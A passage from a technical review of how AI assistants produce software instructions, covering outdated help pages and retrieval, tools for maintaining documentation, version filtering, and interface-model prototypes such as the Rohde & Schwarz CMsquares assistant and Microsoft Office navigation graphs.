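To avoid this, the assistant needs to know that Adobe-owned schemas are an exception and that the user's schema is Adobe-owned. A knowledge graph could supply the exception even if it is documented on a different page, for instance as the triple (Adobe-owned schema, cannot be enabled for, profile). But a system that adds only one triple might choose a different one if the question doesn't mention who owns the schema. The documentation doesn't list the owner of a particular schema. Adobe's assistant has a record of the company's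 objects, but that record can be a day old and doesn't cover every property.

An answer can also be correct for a different product from the one the user has. Sharma and colleagues found that a general language model confused Photoshop with Photoshop Express, a separate app. Steps from a Photoshop help page could accurately reflect the documentation and still be useless in Photoshop Express.

Adobe's researchers tried to reduce such mix-ups by having the Experience Platform assistant ask what the user means. *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant responds to an ambiguous question with buttons for the possible products or objects. The researchers tested it on 100 difficult questions from real users. When it asked for clarification, human annotators agreed that this was necessary 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a simpler method. But it asked in only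 64% of the cases that needed clarification, while the simpler method asked in 83%. The researchers accepted this to avoid bothering users with unnecessary questions. As a result, the assistant may guess in more than a third of the ambiguous cases.

The newer version lets users choose which application an answer should refer to, according to Adobe's interface guide, *AI Assistant*. It also lists the sources behind each answer. Adobe tells users in its training material, *Key takeaways*, to validate answers by checking these sources and the citations in the text. That would expose an invented step or a page about the wrong product. But the user with the Adobe-owned schema would find the steps that had just failed on the cited page, as would someone whose software had changed since Adobe wrote the page.

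## When help pages fall behind the software: a case study in documentation upkeep

An assistant can give outdated instructions for two reasons. Its model may have learned an old version of the software in training and so suggest, for example, SAP's retired XK02 code. Or the assistant may answer from a help page that nobody updated after the software changed. An answer from an old page can look more trustworthy than one from memory because it links to the software maker's own site, where a user who checks will find the same outdated steps.

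### What an outdated page does to an answer

Retrieval can correct a model's outdated knowledge, but an old page can also replace current knowledge. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with 317 cases where official guidance had changed. Sixty concerned software, including the commands that programmers use to call other programs. The researchers first asked each question without a document. When the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short outdated document and counted how often the answer was no longer correct.

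Four open models answered between 38 and 48 of the 60 software questions correctly from memory, so memory alone accounts for many errors when something has changed. The outdated document then overturned 17% to 35% of the correct software answers, compared with 66% to 91% in medicine. The newer GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, losing two of 18 correct software answers and 74 of 83 medical ones. Ahmed and colleagues do not explain why software answers were overturned less often. Perhaps programmers' forums repeat the replacement for an old command so often that the model learns it well. If so, correct answers about menu names in business software, which appear less often in training text, would be easier to overturn.

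The prompt in this test included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. With that instruction, the document overturned 35% of the smaller Qwen model's software answers and 29% of the smaller Llama model's. Without it, the figures were 29% and 16%. The samples are small, but the instruction increased the share of overturned answers for both models in all four subjects. Developers of grounded assistants give similar instructions to stop the model from making things up, but these also make it more likely to follow outdated pages.

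A search may also return the old page and the new one together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this with Wikipedia facts that changed during 2024. They gave each model three passages per question, one of which contained the current answer. The other two were either both unhelpful passages on a similar topic, or one such passage and one with an outdated answer. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

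| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model said it was unsure. One outdated passage at least tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the model was also given the right answer. These models date from 2024, and the largest performed best, so current models would probably do better.

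Many help sites have only one page per topic, so when that page is outdated, a search may find no current version. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, models tended to give confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but were more likely to respond that they did not know when it found neither outdated nor current ones. A company that has no time to correct an outdated page may therefore do better to remove it.

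### How quickly pages go out of date

Suppose each release makes 2% of a product's help pages wrong, there are four releases a year, and nobody corrects anything. If the changes affect pages at random, the share of pages still correct after a year is 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.922, so about 8% are wrong. After three years, about 22% are wrong. If every release affects the same few pages, the share of wrong pages stays at 2%.

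The share of wrong answers can differ from the share of wrong pages because some pages attract far more questions than others. On a site with 1,000 pages, for example, 100 popular pages might account for half of all questions, while each release makes 20 pages wrong.

- If ten of the 20 are popular pages, about 34% of the popular pages and 4% of the others are wrong after a year. About 19% of questions then lead to a wrong page, although only 7% of pages are wrong.
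- If the changes never touch the popular pages, about 4% of questions lead to a wrong page, although 8% of pages are wrong.

Either case is plausible. Software makers often rework their most used features, and users are likely to ask about a button just after it has moved. But popular pages also draw more complaints, so someone may correct them sooner.

A wrong page does not always produce a wrong answer, since the outdated sentence may be irrelevant to the question. But some answers combine several pages. If each page has an 8% chance of being wrong, an answer that draws on three has a 22% chance of using at least one wrong page.

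### The Turku study

*AI-Assisted Automation for Maintaining User Documentation* (Lassila, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, describes how a company keeps its manuals current. Developers write release notes, and a documentation maintainer reads them, searches the manuals for outdated passages, and rewrites those passages. The maintainer has other duties, so new features sometimes reach users before the manuals cover them.

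Lassila built a tool that takes over the search and drafts the corrections:

1. The maintainer pastes the release notes into a chat in Microsoft Teams, or describes the change in free text.
2. A program fetches all the manuals from the company's document store and converts them from Word to plain text.
3. A language model receives the description together with one manual at a time. It looks for a passage that the change has made wrong, and returns the exact wording with a replacement, or reports that the manual needs no update.
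4. The maintainer reviews the proposals one by one and accepts or rejects each. For manuals in other languages, the tool adds a Finnish translation.
5. If the maintainer accepts, the program saves a backup of the manual and replaces the text.

The prompt forbids stylistic changes. It also instructs the model to report no update if it cannot quote the old passage exactly, which should keep it from proposing changes to text that does not exist.

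The maintainer tried the tool on eight real updates, doing each one by hand first and then again with the tool.

| Update | By hand (minutes) | With the tool (minutes) | Was the proposal correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network requirement | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| Changed feature in the web app | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Typing error in a Swedish manual | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Changed feature in the mobile app | 9 | 5 | Partly |
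| Troubleshooting section for the mobile app | 14 | 6 | Yes |
| Login with a second factor | 12 | 7 | Yes |
| User interface | 7 | 6 | No |
| New feature | 18 | no usable result | No |

The interface update is the closest of these cases to the instructions this reference covers. The tool's proposal for that update was wrong, and the tool saved one minute. In the last case, the tool did not identify the feature as new and tried to change unrelated text. The prompt directs the tool to find existing text that has become wrong, but a new feature may not make any existing text wrong. Lassila also suspects that the prompt's design caused the failure.

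Lassila reports a time saving of 48%, which matches the fall from 65 to 34 minutes over the first seven cases but excludes the eighth, which failed. If the maintainer had to write that update by hand, the saving over all eight cases would be at most 37%. Even 37% may overstate the tool's benefit, because the maintainer already knew from the first round which passage to change and what it should say.

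The thesis does not show how often the tool would flag text that is still correct, because every test case started from a change that required an update. Lassila also did not count the outdated passages that the tool missed. These misses are the greater danger, because the maintainer can reject a false flag but never sees a passage that the tool has skipped. The tool also depends on the release notes, and developers may not think a renamed button is worth mentioning.

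The ageing example shows how much the miss rate matters. If a tool found 80% of the pages that each release made wrong, and the maintainer corrected every page it found, about 1.6% of pages would be wrong after a year instead of 8%. If the tool found only half of them, about 4% would be wrong.

### Version labels and filters

Some pages are outdated for one customer but correct for another who still uses the older release. If the software maker labels each page with the release it describes, the assistant can search only the pages for the user's release.

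*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary search handles versions badly. In one example, a component of PyTorch, a machine learning library, gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1. When someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages discuss the setting and the 2.0 page does not. The assistant is then likely to describe a setting that the user doesn't have.

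The researchers asked 869 questions about 882 versions of documents from open-source software projects. GPT-5.4 mini answered 40.5% correctly with ordinary retrieval, and 85.5% when the system first identified the relevant document and version and searched only there. Half of the questions were about the versions themselves, such as which one was the latest or when a feature first appeared. Ordinary retrieval is poorly suited to those questions, so the gain for how-to questions would probably be smaller.

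Filtering by version requires the user's release number, which an assistant inside the application could read from the software. Stuhlmann and colleagues sorted documents by version alone, but business software also differs by edition, country and role. A more basic problem is that a version label does not show whether anyone has checked the page. If a company copies all its help pages into each new release, even neglected pages carry the newest label. If it relabels only the pages it edits, the assistant has to use older pages for everything else, and the labels do not show whether those pages are still accurate or were never updated after the feature changed.

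### Dates and expiry dates

Ranking newer pages higher is simpler, but it pushes some correct pages out of the top results. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, an outdated document appeared among the top five results for 88% of questions. Giving newer documents more weight reduced this to 50%, but the current document also appeared less often, for 70% of questions instead of 87%.

The date of the last edit can also mislead. When the maintainer in Turku's case study corrected a typing error in the Swedish manual, the file got a new date, although nobody had necessarily checked its other instructions. Ahmed and colleagues tried a ranking that favored recent documents. It reduced the share of overturned answers in law and medicine by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but it never selected the current document when they were wrong.

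Stating when a document stopped applying works much better than stating when it was written. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different dates for "today", one before the guidance changed, when the old answer was right, and one after, when the new answer was right. Given only the dates, the two largest models switched correctly in six and seven of 50 cases. When a small table also gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, both switched correctly in all 50, though two smaller models improved far less.

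Someone has to supply that end date, however, and a company that knows a page has expired could usually correct it instead. The date is most useful for old pages that the company keeps for customers on earlier releases. An expiry date set in advance, such as a year after publication, is a guess, because the next release may make the page wrong within a month or the page may stay accurate for ten years. A single date also covers the whole page, whereas *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that each fact in a document has its own period of validity. A release may change one label in an eight-step procedure and leave the other seven steps correct.

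### Testing the instructions

All these methods rely on what people have written about the software. A company can also test the software directly, with a script that carries out the documented steps in a test copy after every release and reports any button it cannot find. This would catch a renamed button even if the release notes didn't mention the change.

Such a test covers only the role, edition and settings of the test copy. Unless someone has specified the expected result, it can also pass when the steps run but lead to the wrong result. In the supplier example, a script could set up a 30-day payment code without error but never assign it to the supplier. The scripts and an interface model also need upkeep, because a new layout can break them even when a person could still follow the instructions.

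*Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (Guy, Yablonski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less laborious way to check the documentation of the Rubin astronomical observatory in Chile. Staff would regularly ask the observatory's assistant a fixed set of questions. A wrong answer may reveal pages that contradict each other, and a missing answer may reveal a gap. One test question asks whether tutorials for an earlier data release also work with a later one. Guy and colleagues list outdated and duplicate pages among the causes of their prototype's poor answers, but have not yet measured how many errors this check would find. The expected answers can also go out of date, and an assistant that repeats an old page would then pass.

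## A written model of the interface: the Rohde & Schwarz prototype

Help pages describe software in prose, which a program can't easily compare with the real buttons. An interface model makes the comparison easier because it lists the controls as structured data. *An LLM-based Method to Generate Instructions for Users* (Gerçel, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes an assistant built on such a model for Rohde & Schwarz, a German maker of test equipment.

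The software is CMsquares, the browser-based interface of an instrument for testing 5G devices, according to Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®CMX500 5G one-box signaling tester*. CMsquares is not business software, but its users, like those of accounting or purchasing systems, struggle to find the right control among many menus. The assistant used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

### The fields of the interface model

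Gerçel wrote the interface model by hand as a text file. Each control has five required fields and can have several optional ones, of which these are the most important:

| Field | What it records | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A unique identifier for the control | Yes |
| ComponentUserName | The name to use when addressing the user | Yes |
| ComponentSelector | An expression that finds the control in the web page's code | Yes |
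| Path | The address of the page that contains the control | Yes |
| ComponentType | Button, text, dropdown and so on | Yes |
| Label | The text visible on the control | No |
| Description | A reference to a help document | No |
| IsGlobalView | Whether the control is visible on every page | No |
| IsExpandable | Whether the control can expand or shrink | No |
| CanBeDisabled | Whether the control can be greyed out | No |
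| Attributes | Details specific to this type of control | No |

Entries for the menu button and the setting that changes the background colour might look like this. The control names come from the project, but the selectors, paths and the fields "Opens" and "Options" are illustrative.

```
- ID: HamburgerBtn
  ComponentUserName: Hamburger Button
  ComponentSelector: "#main-menu-button"
  Path: /home
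  ComponentType: Button
  IsGlobalView: true
  Attributes:
    Opens: MenuSection

- ID: ColorSetDropdown
  ComponentUserName: Color Set Dropdown
  ComponentSelector: "#color-set"
  Path: /settings
  ComponentType: Dropdown
  Attributes:
    Options: [Light background, Dark background]
```

A control's entry can list the controls it contains, such as the buttons in a menu, and record what happens when the user operates it, such as opening a menu or another page. These links form a navigation graph. Gerçel left out whatever the language model could infer. For example, pages have no entries of their own because the paths show which controls belong to which page. Buttons also share a common definition, so nobody has to write in each button's entry that the user presses it.

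The required fields in Gerçel's interface model do not state what a control is for, so the language model has to infer this mainly from the control's name, type and surroundings. *Large Language User Interfaces* (Wasti, Neshati and Pu, 2024) presents an earlier interface model whose sample entry, for the location field of a weather application, includes a short explanation that users enter the place there.

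The assistant sends the description with every request, so it doesn't rely on a search that could pick the wrong passage, as can happen with help pages. However, the description has to fit in the prompt. Gerçel reached this limit after describing only part of CMsquares and had to use separate descriptions for different test tasks. Current models accept much longer prompts, but someone still has to write the entries. Software can do some of this work, and van Dam (2025) proposes that an application supply its own navigation graph to the assistant.

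### From the request to the highlighted button

Suppose a user wants to change the background colour of CMsquares and types this into the chat panel. The assistant then works as follows:

1. A program combines the request with the interface model, the address of the current page and a description of the required answer format. It asks the language model for the shortest route from that page.
2. The language model returns a list of steps. Each step contains an action, the control's name and its selector, with dollar signs marking where the step begins and ends.
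3. The program separates the words for the user from the selectors. It tolerates small deviations in punctuation, because the language model sometimes changes the quotation marks.
4. The chat panel displays the steps, and the user can follow them unaided or switch on guidance.
5. With guidance on, the program highlights the menu button in green. Once the user has opened the menu, it highlights the Settings button, and on the settings page it highlights the Color Set dropdown.

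The separate name for the user solves a problem seen in an early answer to the same request. The project's introductory slides, Gerçel's *An LLM-based Method to Generate Instructions for Users* (2024), include that answer, which directed the user to "HamburgerBtn" and to a "ColorSetDropdown" inside the "ColorSetDiv". These names come from the description of the interface, and a user would not find them on the screen. Such a step can be as hard to follow as one with an invented button, even though the control exists.

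Before displaying the list, the program checks only its format. If the language model invented a button, the user would see it among the steps, and the program would not look for it on the page until the user switched on guidance. An interface model makes stricter checks possible:

- The program can look up each selector in the interface model, which catches invented controls.
- It can compare each name with the entry for that selector. Otherwise a step could say "Save" while its selector points to the Delete button. A simpler solution is to have the language model return only identifiers, and let the program insert the names from the entries.
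- It can follow the links from each control to the next, which catches missing navigation steps.
- It can look for each control on the live page, which catches controls that are hidden or disabled, or that have disappeared since someone wrote the entry.

Gerçel's thesis describes only the last of these checks, which is useful because agents often fail in this way. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to information about the interface that was nonexistent, outdated or not tied to the control the agent was about to use. One agent tried to tap element number 70 on a screen with 66 detected elements. The study recommends checking such information against the live interface before passing it to the agent.

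A live check can still succeed on the wrong control. One of Gerçel's sample steps is to press the Test Environment tab, and the selector identifies that tab as the first cell in its group. If a new release put another tab first, the program would find that tab visible and highlight it, while the text still read "Test Environment". A selector based on a permanent identifier would avoid this.

### How the guidance chooses the next step

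The language model produces the whole list at once, and an ordinary program then guides the user through it. This avoids a delay at every click. The program follows these rules:

1. It starts at the end of the list and works backwards until it finds a step whose control is visible on the page, and highlights that control.
2. After each click or key press, it checks whether the control for the next step is visible. If so, it moves on to that step.
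3. If the next control is not visible but the current one is, it keeps the current one highlighted.
4. If neither is visible, it searches backwards through the whole list again.
5. If it finds none of the controls, it sends the request to the language model again, with the address of the current page.
6. If the control it needs is disabled, it asks the language model how to enable it, guides the user through those steps, and then returns to the original request.

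Working backwards lets users skip steps they don't need. Someone who is already on the settings page goes straight to the Color Set dropdown, even if the list begins at the main menu. The rules also help when the user makes a mistake. In Gerçel's demonstration, the user opened the menu and then accidentally clicked elsewhere, which closed it. The Settings button was no longer visible, so the program highlighted the menu button again.

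These rules use visibility as a sign of progress. That works for navigation, where each click reveals the next control, but it can fail on a form. Suppose the user must enter an address and then press Save, and both controls are visible from the start. According to Gerçel's pseudocode, the program would begin with the last visible control and highlight Save before the user had entered anything. The pseudocode omits some details, so the prototype may handle forms better.

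The program does not always recover from a missing step either. If the list omits Settings and goes directly from the menu button to the Color Set dropdown, the user opens the menu but is not told to press Settings. The dropdown is not visible yet, but the menu button probably still is, so under rule 3 the program keeps highlighting the menu button. Pressing it again may close the menu. Gerçel writes that the assistant requests new steps when it encounters a gap, but under these rules it does so only if none of the listed controls is visible. If the list includes a button that appears on every page, the assistant never requests new steps.

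The program also doesn't check whether the user achieved the result. It displays a message that all steps are complete when it highlights the last control. In the demonstration, the message appeared before the user had chosen a colour.

### What the tests measured

Gerçel first tested whether a language model could understand the interface model, by giving it descriptions of parts of CMsquares and asking eight kinds of question. Gerçel repeated each question three times, clearing the conversation history in between.

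| Question | Trials | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What can the user do with this control? | 24 | 0 |
| Which controls are visible on this page? | 12 | 0 |
| Which control contains this one? | 18 | 0 |
| Can this control achieve a particular task? | 24 | Several |
| If one control is visible, is another visible too? | 24 | 0 |
| Which steps lead from this page to a control? | 24 | 0 |
| Which steps lead from one control to another? | 24 | 0 |
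| Which control enables or disables this one? | 15 | 0 |

The last four kinds of question concern navigation, and the language model answered correctly in all 87 trials. Because questions were repeated, the trials cover only 29 different ones. If those were a random sample of navigation questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Even so, the model could clearly follow the links between controls.

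All the errors occurred on questions about whether a control could achieve a task. Each was a false positive, in which the language model answered that the control could achieve the task when it could not. The 24 trials also included achievable tasks, so the error rate on tasks that the control could not achieve must be higher than the overall rate.

One question of this kind was whether a user could create a new colour with the Color Set dropdown. Gerçel attributes the errors to the language model confusing different meanings of a word, and says the interface model was not to blame. But the interface model may have contributed, because this question requires knowing the limits of what a control does, and no required field records those limits. The other questions can be answered from the recorded fields and links.

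The second test was closer to real use. Gerçel sent 48 requests through the assistant's own code and compared the returned steps with the expected ones. Of these, 36 covered three possible tasks, each requested three times from each of four starting pages. The other 12 were four impossible requests, each sent three times: ordering a hamburger, and creating an IP router, a new colour and a movie.

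| Request | Types of error that occurred |
|---|---|
| Change the background colour | Unnecessarily long route |
| Change a network setting | Unnecessarily long route; missing steps |
| Create a measurement and view the results | Unnecessarily long route; missing steps; no steps at all |
| Impossible requests | Steps returned although none could work |

Most answers to each kind of request were correct. Most of the errors were unnecessarily long routes that started at the main page because the language model did not account for the user's location. These routes cause little trouble when guidance is on, because the program skips to the nearest visible control. When the language model returns no steps for a possible task, the program resends the request, which takes extra time but often works. Harder tasks produced more types of error, and the measurement task could take up to 25 steps.

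None of Gerçel's error types is an invented control. If those types cover every wrong answer, the language model invented no controls in 36 trials where the task was possible. This is the thesis's best evidence that an interface model prevents fabricated instructions, but it comes from only three tasks. The test descriptions also included only the relevant controls and some unrelated ones from the same pages. A description of the whole application would contain more controls for the language model to confuse.

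Gerçel did not run the same requests without the interface model, so the thesis does not show how much the model reduced errors. The reduction may well have been large, because CMsquares is a specialised product and GPT-4o mini probably learned little about its menus in training. A comparison with retrieval from the application's existing documentation would be more useful, because if retrieval worked equally well, Rohde & Schwarz would not need to write and maintain the interface model.

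Interviews with 15 employees provide some evidence that the guidance is useful. The employees tried the three possible tasks, and most found the instructions clear and the highlighting helpful. Seven of them knew the application very well, including two who had supervised the assistant's development, and the other eight knew it less well. Gerçel asked for their opinions but did not report how many tasks they completed or how long they took. The tasks did not include an impossible request, so the interviews also could not show whether users would notice that the assistant was leading them to the wrong place.

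One participant suggested adding a check to each instruction, such as "after that, you should see xy". This would help users notice a wrong turn, and a program could generate many of these checks from the links in the interface model. *Service-Embedded Interaction for LLM Assistance* (Skodawessely, Jung and Zinke-Wehlmann, 2025) describes a similar assistant for complex web applications and also concludes that it needs further work before it is fully reliable.

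### Steps for impossible requests

Gerçel considers only one of the four error types unrecoverable, the one in which the model returns steps for an impossible request. Suppose a user asks how to create a new colour, and the language model returns the route to the Color Set dropdown. The program finds and highlights the menu button, the Settings button and the dropdown in turn, then reports that all steps are complete, even though the dropdown only offers a choice between a light and a dark background.

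Stricter checks against the interface model would not help. They could establish that

- every control in the list exists,
- each control leads to the next, and
- each control is visible and enabled when the user reaches it.

None of these conditions depends on what the user asked for. The same three steps pass every check whether the user wants to change the background colour or create a new colour, though they are correct only for changing the background. To catch this error, a program has to determine whether the control serves the user's purpose, which is what the language model got wrong.

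In CMsquares, the user in this example would probably notice the mistake at the dropdown. The consequences can be worse in business software. The clerk who asks about paying in two instalments might follow instructions to the real Payment Terms page and change an existing code there, which could alter other suppliers' due dates.

Three of Gerçel's four impossible requests share a word with something in CMsquares, which has a hamburger button, IP settings and a colour menu. Such overlaps make good tests, but real users will rarely make requests as unrelated to the software as ordering food. More often, they will ask for something close to an existing feature, such as a third background colour, which may be harder to recognise as impossible.

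#### Why asking again makes it worse

The prototype's prompt doesn't specify a reply for impossible requests. It describes the format for steps and adds, "Please only return the steps like this format". Gerçel expected the language model to answer impossible requests with ordinary text, and the program to recognise that text by its missing dollar signs. But a badly formatted answer to a possible request looks the same to the program, so it treats both as failures and sends the request again.

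For an impossible request, repetition discards the right answer and gives the language model another chance to produce a wrong one. If the model returns steps for such a request 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of it doing so at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Repetition does help with possible requests. If the model fails to return steps for 10% of them, three independent attempts reduce the failure rate to 0.1%.

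Gerçel noticed the problem and limited retries to three, having found that the language model returned steps even for impossible requests after three attempts. The program sends the same prompt each time, so there is no obvious reason why a fourth attempt should be riskier than the first, but each attempt adds to the total risk. The 48 trials appear to have scored single answers, because Gerçel counts an empty answer as an error that a retry might fix. If so, users who make impossible requests would receive useless steps more often than in the test.

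#### Giving the language model a way to refuse

An explicit reply for impossible requests would let the program tell them from formatting errors and stop asking. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) adds such an option to the prompts of several agents. If an instruction contradicts itself or does not match the screen, the agent has to end the task with a label such as "failure" or "IMPOSSIBLE".

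GPT-4o mini can follow an instruction to abstain, at least in simple cases. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), it received 100 general questions without the evidence needed to answer them. It answered all of them by default, and none when instructed to abstain if evidence was missing. But abstaining was right for every question, so the test does not show whether the model would also refuse questions it should answer.

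Refusing is probably harder when the prompt includes an interface model, because it contains plausible steps. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) tested language models as industrial maintenance advisers with a written procedure to follow. When the operator reported something the procedure did not cover, the models still made errors, even with a prompt that made checking for coverage their main task. Newer models will not necessarily solve this problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier research that found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining.

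Gerçel's description covers only part of CMsquares, so a control missing from it may exist in the application. If the description were complete, the lack of a control for creating colours would be good evidence that users can't create them. An assistant that treats everything outside the partial description as impossible will wrongly refuse some requests. It could instead say that it has no instructions for the task, but then, as with Bloomberg's EvidenT, users would not be told clearly when a task is impossible.

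Wasti and colleagues use a similarity threshold to avoid matching a request to a control that doesn't fit. Their system compares the request with the description of each control and can ask the user to try again if the best match is too weak. This would probably catch a request to order a hamburger in an application where no control has a similar name. It is less suited to unsupported requests that resemble a real feature. For example, "create a new colour" is very similar to a description of the colour menu.

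A separate feasibility check can catch more of these cases, but it also wrongly refuses some possible requests. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested such checks for agents, using 54 impossible instructions, such as using a control that was not there, and 510 possible ones. One method detected 78.0% of the impossible instructions. Another detected only 68.5% but wrongly rejected 3.3% of the possible ones, the lowest rate among the methods.

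Whether 3.3% is acceptable depends on how often users make impossible requests. If 50 of 1,000 requests are impossible, the more cautious method would correctly reject about 34 of them and wrongly reject about 31 of the 950 possible ones, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes. An assistant with this error rate should present a refusal as uncertain and let the user ask for the steps anyway, as Adobe did with its "ask anyway" option.

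## Larger models of software: Microsoft Office menus and SAP business processes

Gerçel wrote the description of CMsquares by hand and covered only part of the software. Two research systems describe much larger software and use programs to generate most of the descriptions. One maps the menus of Microsoft Office, and the other maps the records and business processes behind SAP's S/4HANA. Both systems provide their descriptions to agents. An assistant could use the same descriptions to write instructions, but some of the benefit may be lost when a person does the clicking instead of an agent.

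### How a program maps Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Wang, Li and Chen (2026), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, present the Declarative Model Interface (DMI). With DMI, a language model names the control it wants to use, and an ordinary program works out how to get there. For this, the program needs a navigation graph of the application, which another program builds by exploring:

1. It reads the list of controls on the screen through Windows UI Automation, a system interface that also serves accessibility tools.
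2. It clicks one control and reads the list again. If new controls have appeared, it records a link from the clicked control to each of them.
3. It clicks the new controls in turn, following each branch to its end before it goes back and tries the next.

The resulting graphs contain more than 4,000 controls for each of the three applications.

The exploration needs some human help. The program cannot get back after clicking some buttons, such as an Account button that opens a web browser, so an operator lists these buttons for it to avoid. Other controls appear only in certain situations. For example, PowerPoint shows its Picture Format tab only when the user has selected an image, so the operator inserts one and the program explores again.

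The language model receives the graph as text, which gives each control's name, type, number and sometimes a description, with the controls it leads to in square brackets. Each control takes about 15 tokens (word fragments), so including the whole graph would make every request expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore include only the upper levels and leave out long lists such as font names. This leaves about 2,000 controls for Excel and 1,000 each for Word and PowerPoint. The language model can request the rest.

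### From a named destination to a route

Here is a simplified piece of Word with five controls:

```
Home --> Font Color -------+
  |                        +--> More Colors --> Red
  +----> Underline Color --+
```

Two routes lead to Red, and they have different effects. One turns the letters red and the other turns the underline red, so "Red" alone does not identify a destination. The program could copy More Colors and Red so that each menu had its own, but copies multiply. If a route passed through ten menus in a row, each with two entrances, the last control would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. Wang and colleagues copy small shared parts and store large ones once, with a numbered entrance for each route:

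```
Home(Tab)_1[Font Color(Menu)_2[entrance_6], Underline Color(Menu)_3[entrance_7]]
More Colors(Button)_4[Red(ListItem)_5]
```

To make text red, the language model returns control 5 and entrance 6. The program traces the route backwards from Red to More Colors, through entrance 6 to Font Color, and then to Home. It reverses this route and, like Gerçel's guidance, starts from the last control on it that is already visible.

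An assistant could print this route as instructions, using the names in the graph. That would prevent some errors but not others:

| Possible error when the user wants red text | Result |
|---|---|
| The language model invents a control called Scarlet | The graph has no such control, so the program can reject the answer |
| The language model would have forgotten More Colors | The program adds it to the route |
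| The language model would have placed Font Color under another tab | The program takes its position from the graph |
| The language model chooses Red through Underline Color | The route works, but the underline turns red |
| The user asks for flashing text, which the software does not offer, and the language model chooses Red | The route works but does not do what the user wants |
| A new release has moved More Colors | The program gives an outdated route |

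Steps can also be missing because the language model left out a destination. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user wants a blue background on every slide. This takes six clicks in PowerPoint but only two destinations, Blue and Apply to All. If the language model names only Blue, the program computes a correct route to it, but the other slides don't change.

Some of the program's behavior would also need to change. If the current window has no control from the route, the program closes it, clicking OK rather than Cancel when it can, to keep any changes. A user who has opened the wrong window and begun filling it in may not want to save those changes, so an assistant should ask first.

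### Does the graph help by itself?

Wang and colleagues tested DMI on 27 Office tasks from OSWorld-W, a collection of Windows tasks for agents, and ran each task three times. They compared it with an agent that used only clicks and keystrokes. A third agent received the text of the graph but still had to do its own clicking.

| Language model | Reasoning effort | Clicks only | Clicks, with the graph as text | DMI |
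|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.4% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 23.5% | Not tested | 40.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Medium | 17.3% | 23.5% | 43.2% |

DMI raised success in every setting, but the graph alone made little difference. With the graph as text, GPT-5 succeeded in two fewer of its 81 runs and GPT-5-mini in five more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from DMI's commands. Besides finding the route, these also include setting a scrollbar to a given position, selecting lines and reading the full contents of cells.

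Much of this benefit would probably not carry over to guidance. GPT-5 failed 45 runs when it had only clicks. In 14 of them it could not find or reach the right control, and in seven it failed at a complex action such as dragging. People rarely need help with dragging, and they are better than GPT-5 at spotting a button on the screen.

In over 61% of the successful DMI runs with GPT-5 at medium effort, a single call to the language model was enough to carry out the user's request. The model could therefore often choose all its destinations before any menus were open. This result is more encouraging for written instructions, because an assistant has to do the same when it writes a complete how-to answer.

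The remaining errors would also carry over to an assistant that guides users. Of DMI's 21 failed runs in that setting, Wang and colleagues trace nine to ambiguous task descriptions, only one to a mistake in the graph, and six to misunderstandings of what a control does. For example, the subscript option in Word's Find and Replace window applies to the whole search field, not just the characters selected in it. If an assistant misunderstood this, a user who followed its instructions would get the wrong result.

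GPT-5 may also have gained little from the graph because it had already learned Office's menus in training. A graph could help more with a specialised accounting system, but none of these tests covers one. Two studies of phone apps found larger benefits from a graph.

In *GraphPilot*, Yu, Luo and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o write out all the steps for a task, usually in a single call. They counted a task as complete only if the steps exactly matched a reference answer, so their measure is closer to answer accuracy than those used in most tests of agents. GraphPilot completed 74.1% of 158 tasks. When the researchers removed the links that show which page each control opens, the rate fell to 60.8%. Unlike Gerçel's prototype, GraphPilot also checks the finished steps against the graph, but this check added only 1.3 percentage points, or two tasks. With the links in its prompt, GPT-4o seldom made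 the kind of mistake the check can correct.

In *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single destination and a short route in plain text, similar to the instructions a person would receive, instead of a whole graph. They tested only whether the agent reached the right page. On 84 tasks, success rose from 59.5% to 71.4% with one language model and from 52.4% to 58.3% with another, but neither increase was statistically significant.

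Routes written by people did better, reaching 79.8% with the first of these models, because automatic exploration records detours. The graph also lacked the right page for 29 of the 84 tasks. Orsini and colleagues classified 48 failures and found that 22 began with the wrong destination.

A direct test would give people the computed routes and measure how many tasks they complete. *GuideWeb* (2026), the closest benchmark, tests automatically written guides inside web applications, but only on main pages and not for tasks that span several pages. The Office figures are also getting old, since GPT-5 dates from 2025. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which uses different tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

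### The cost of keeping a graph current

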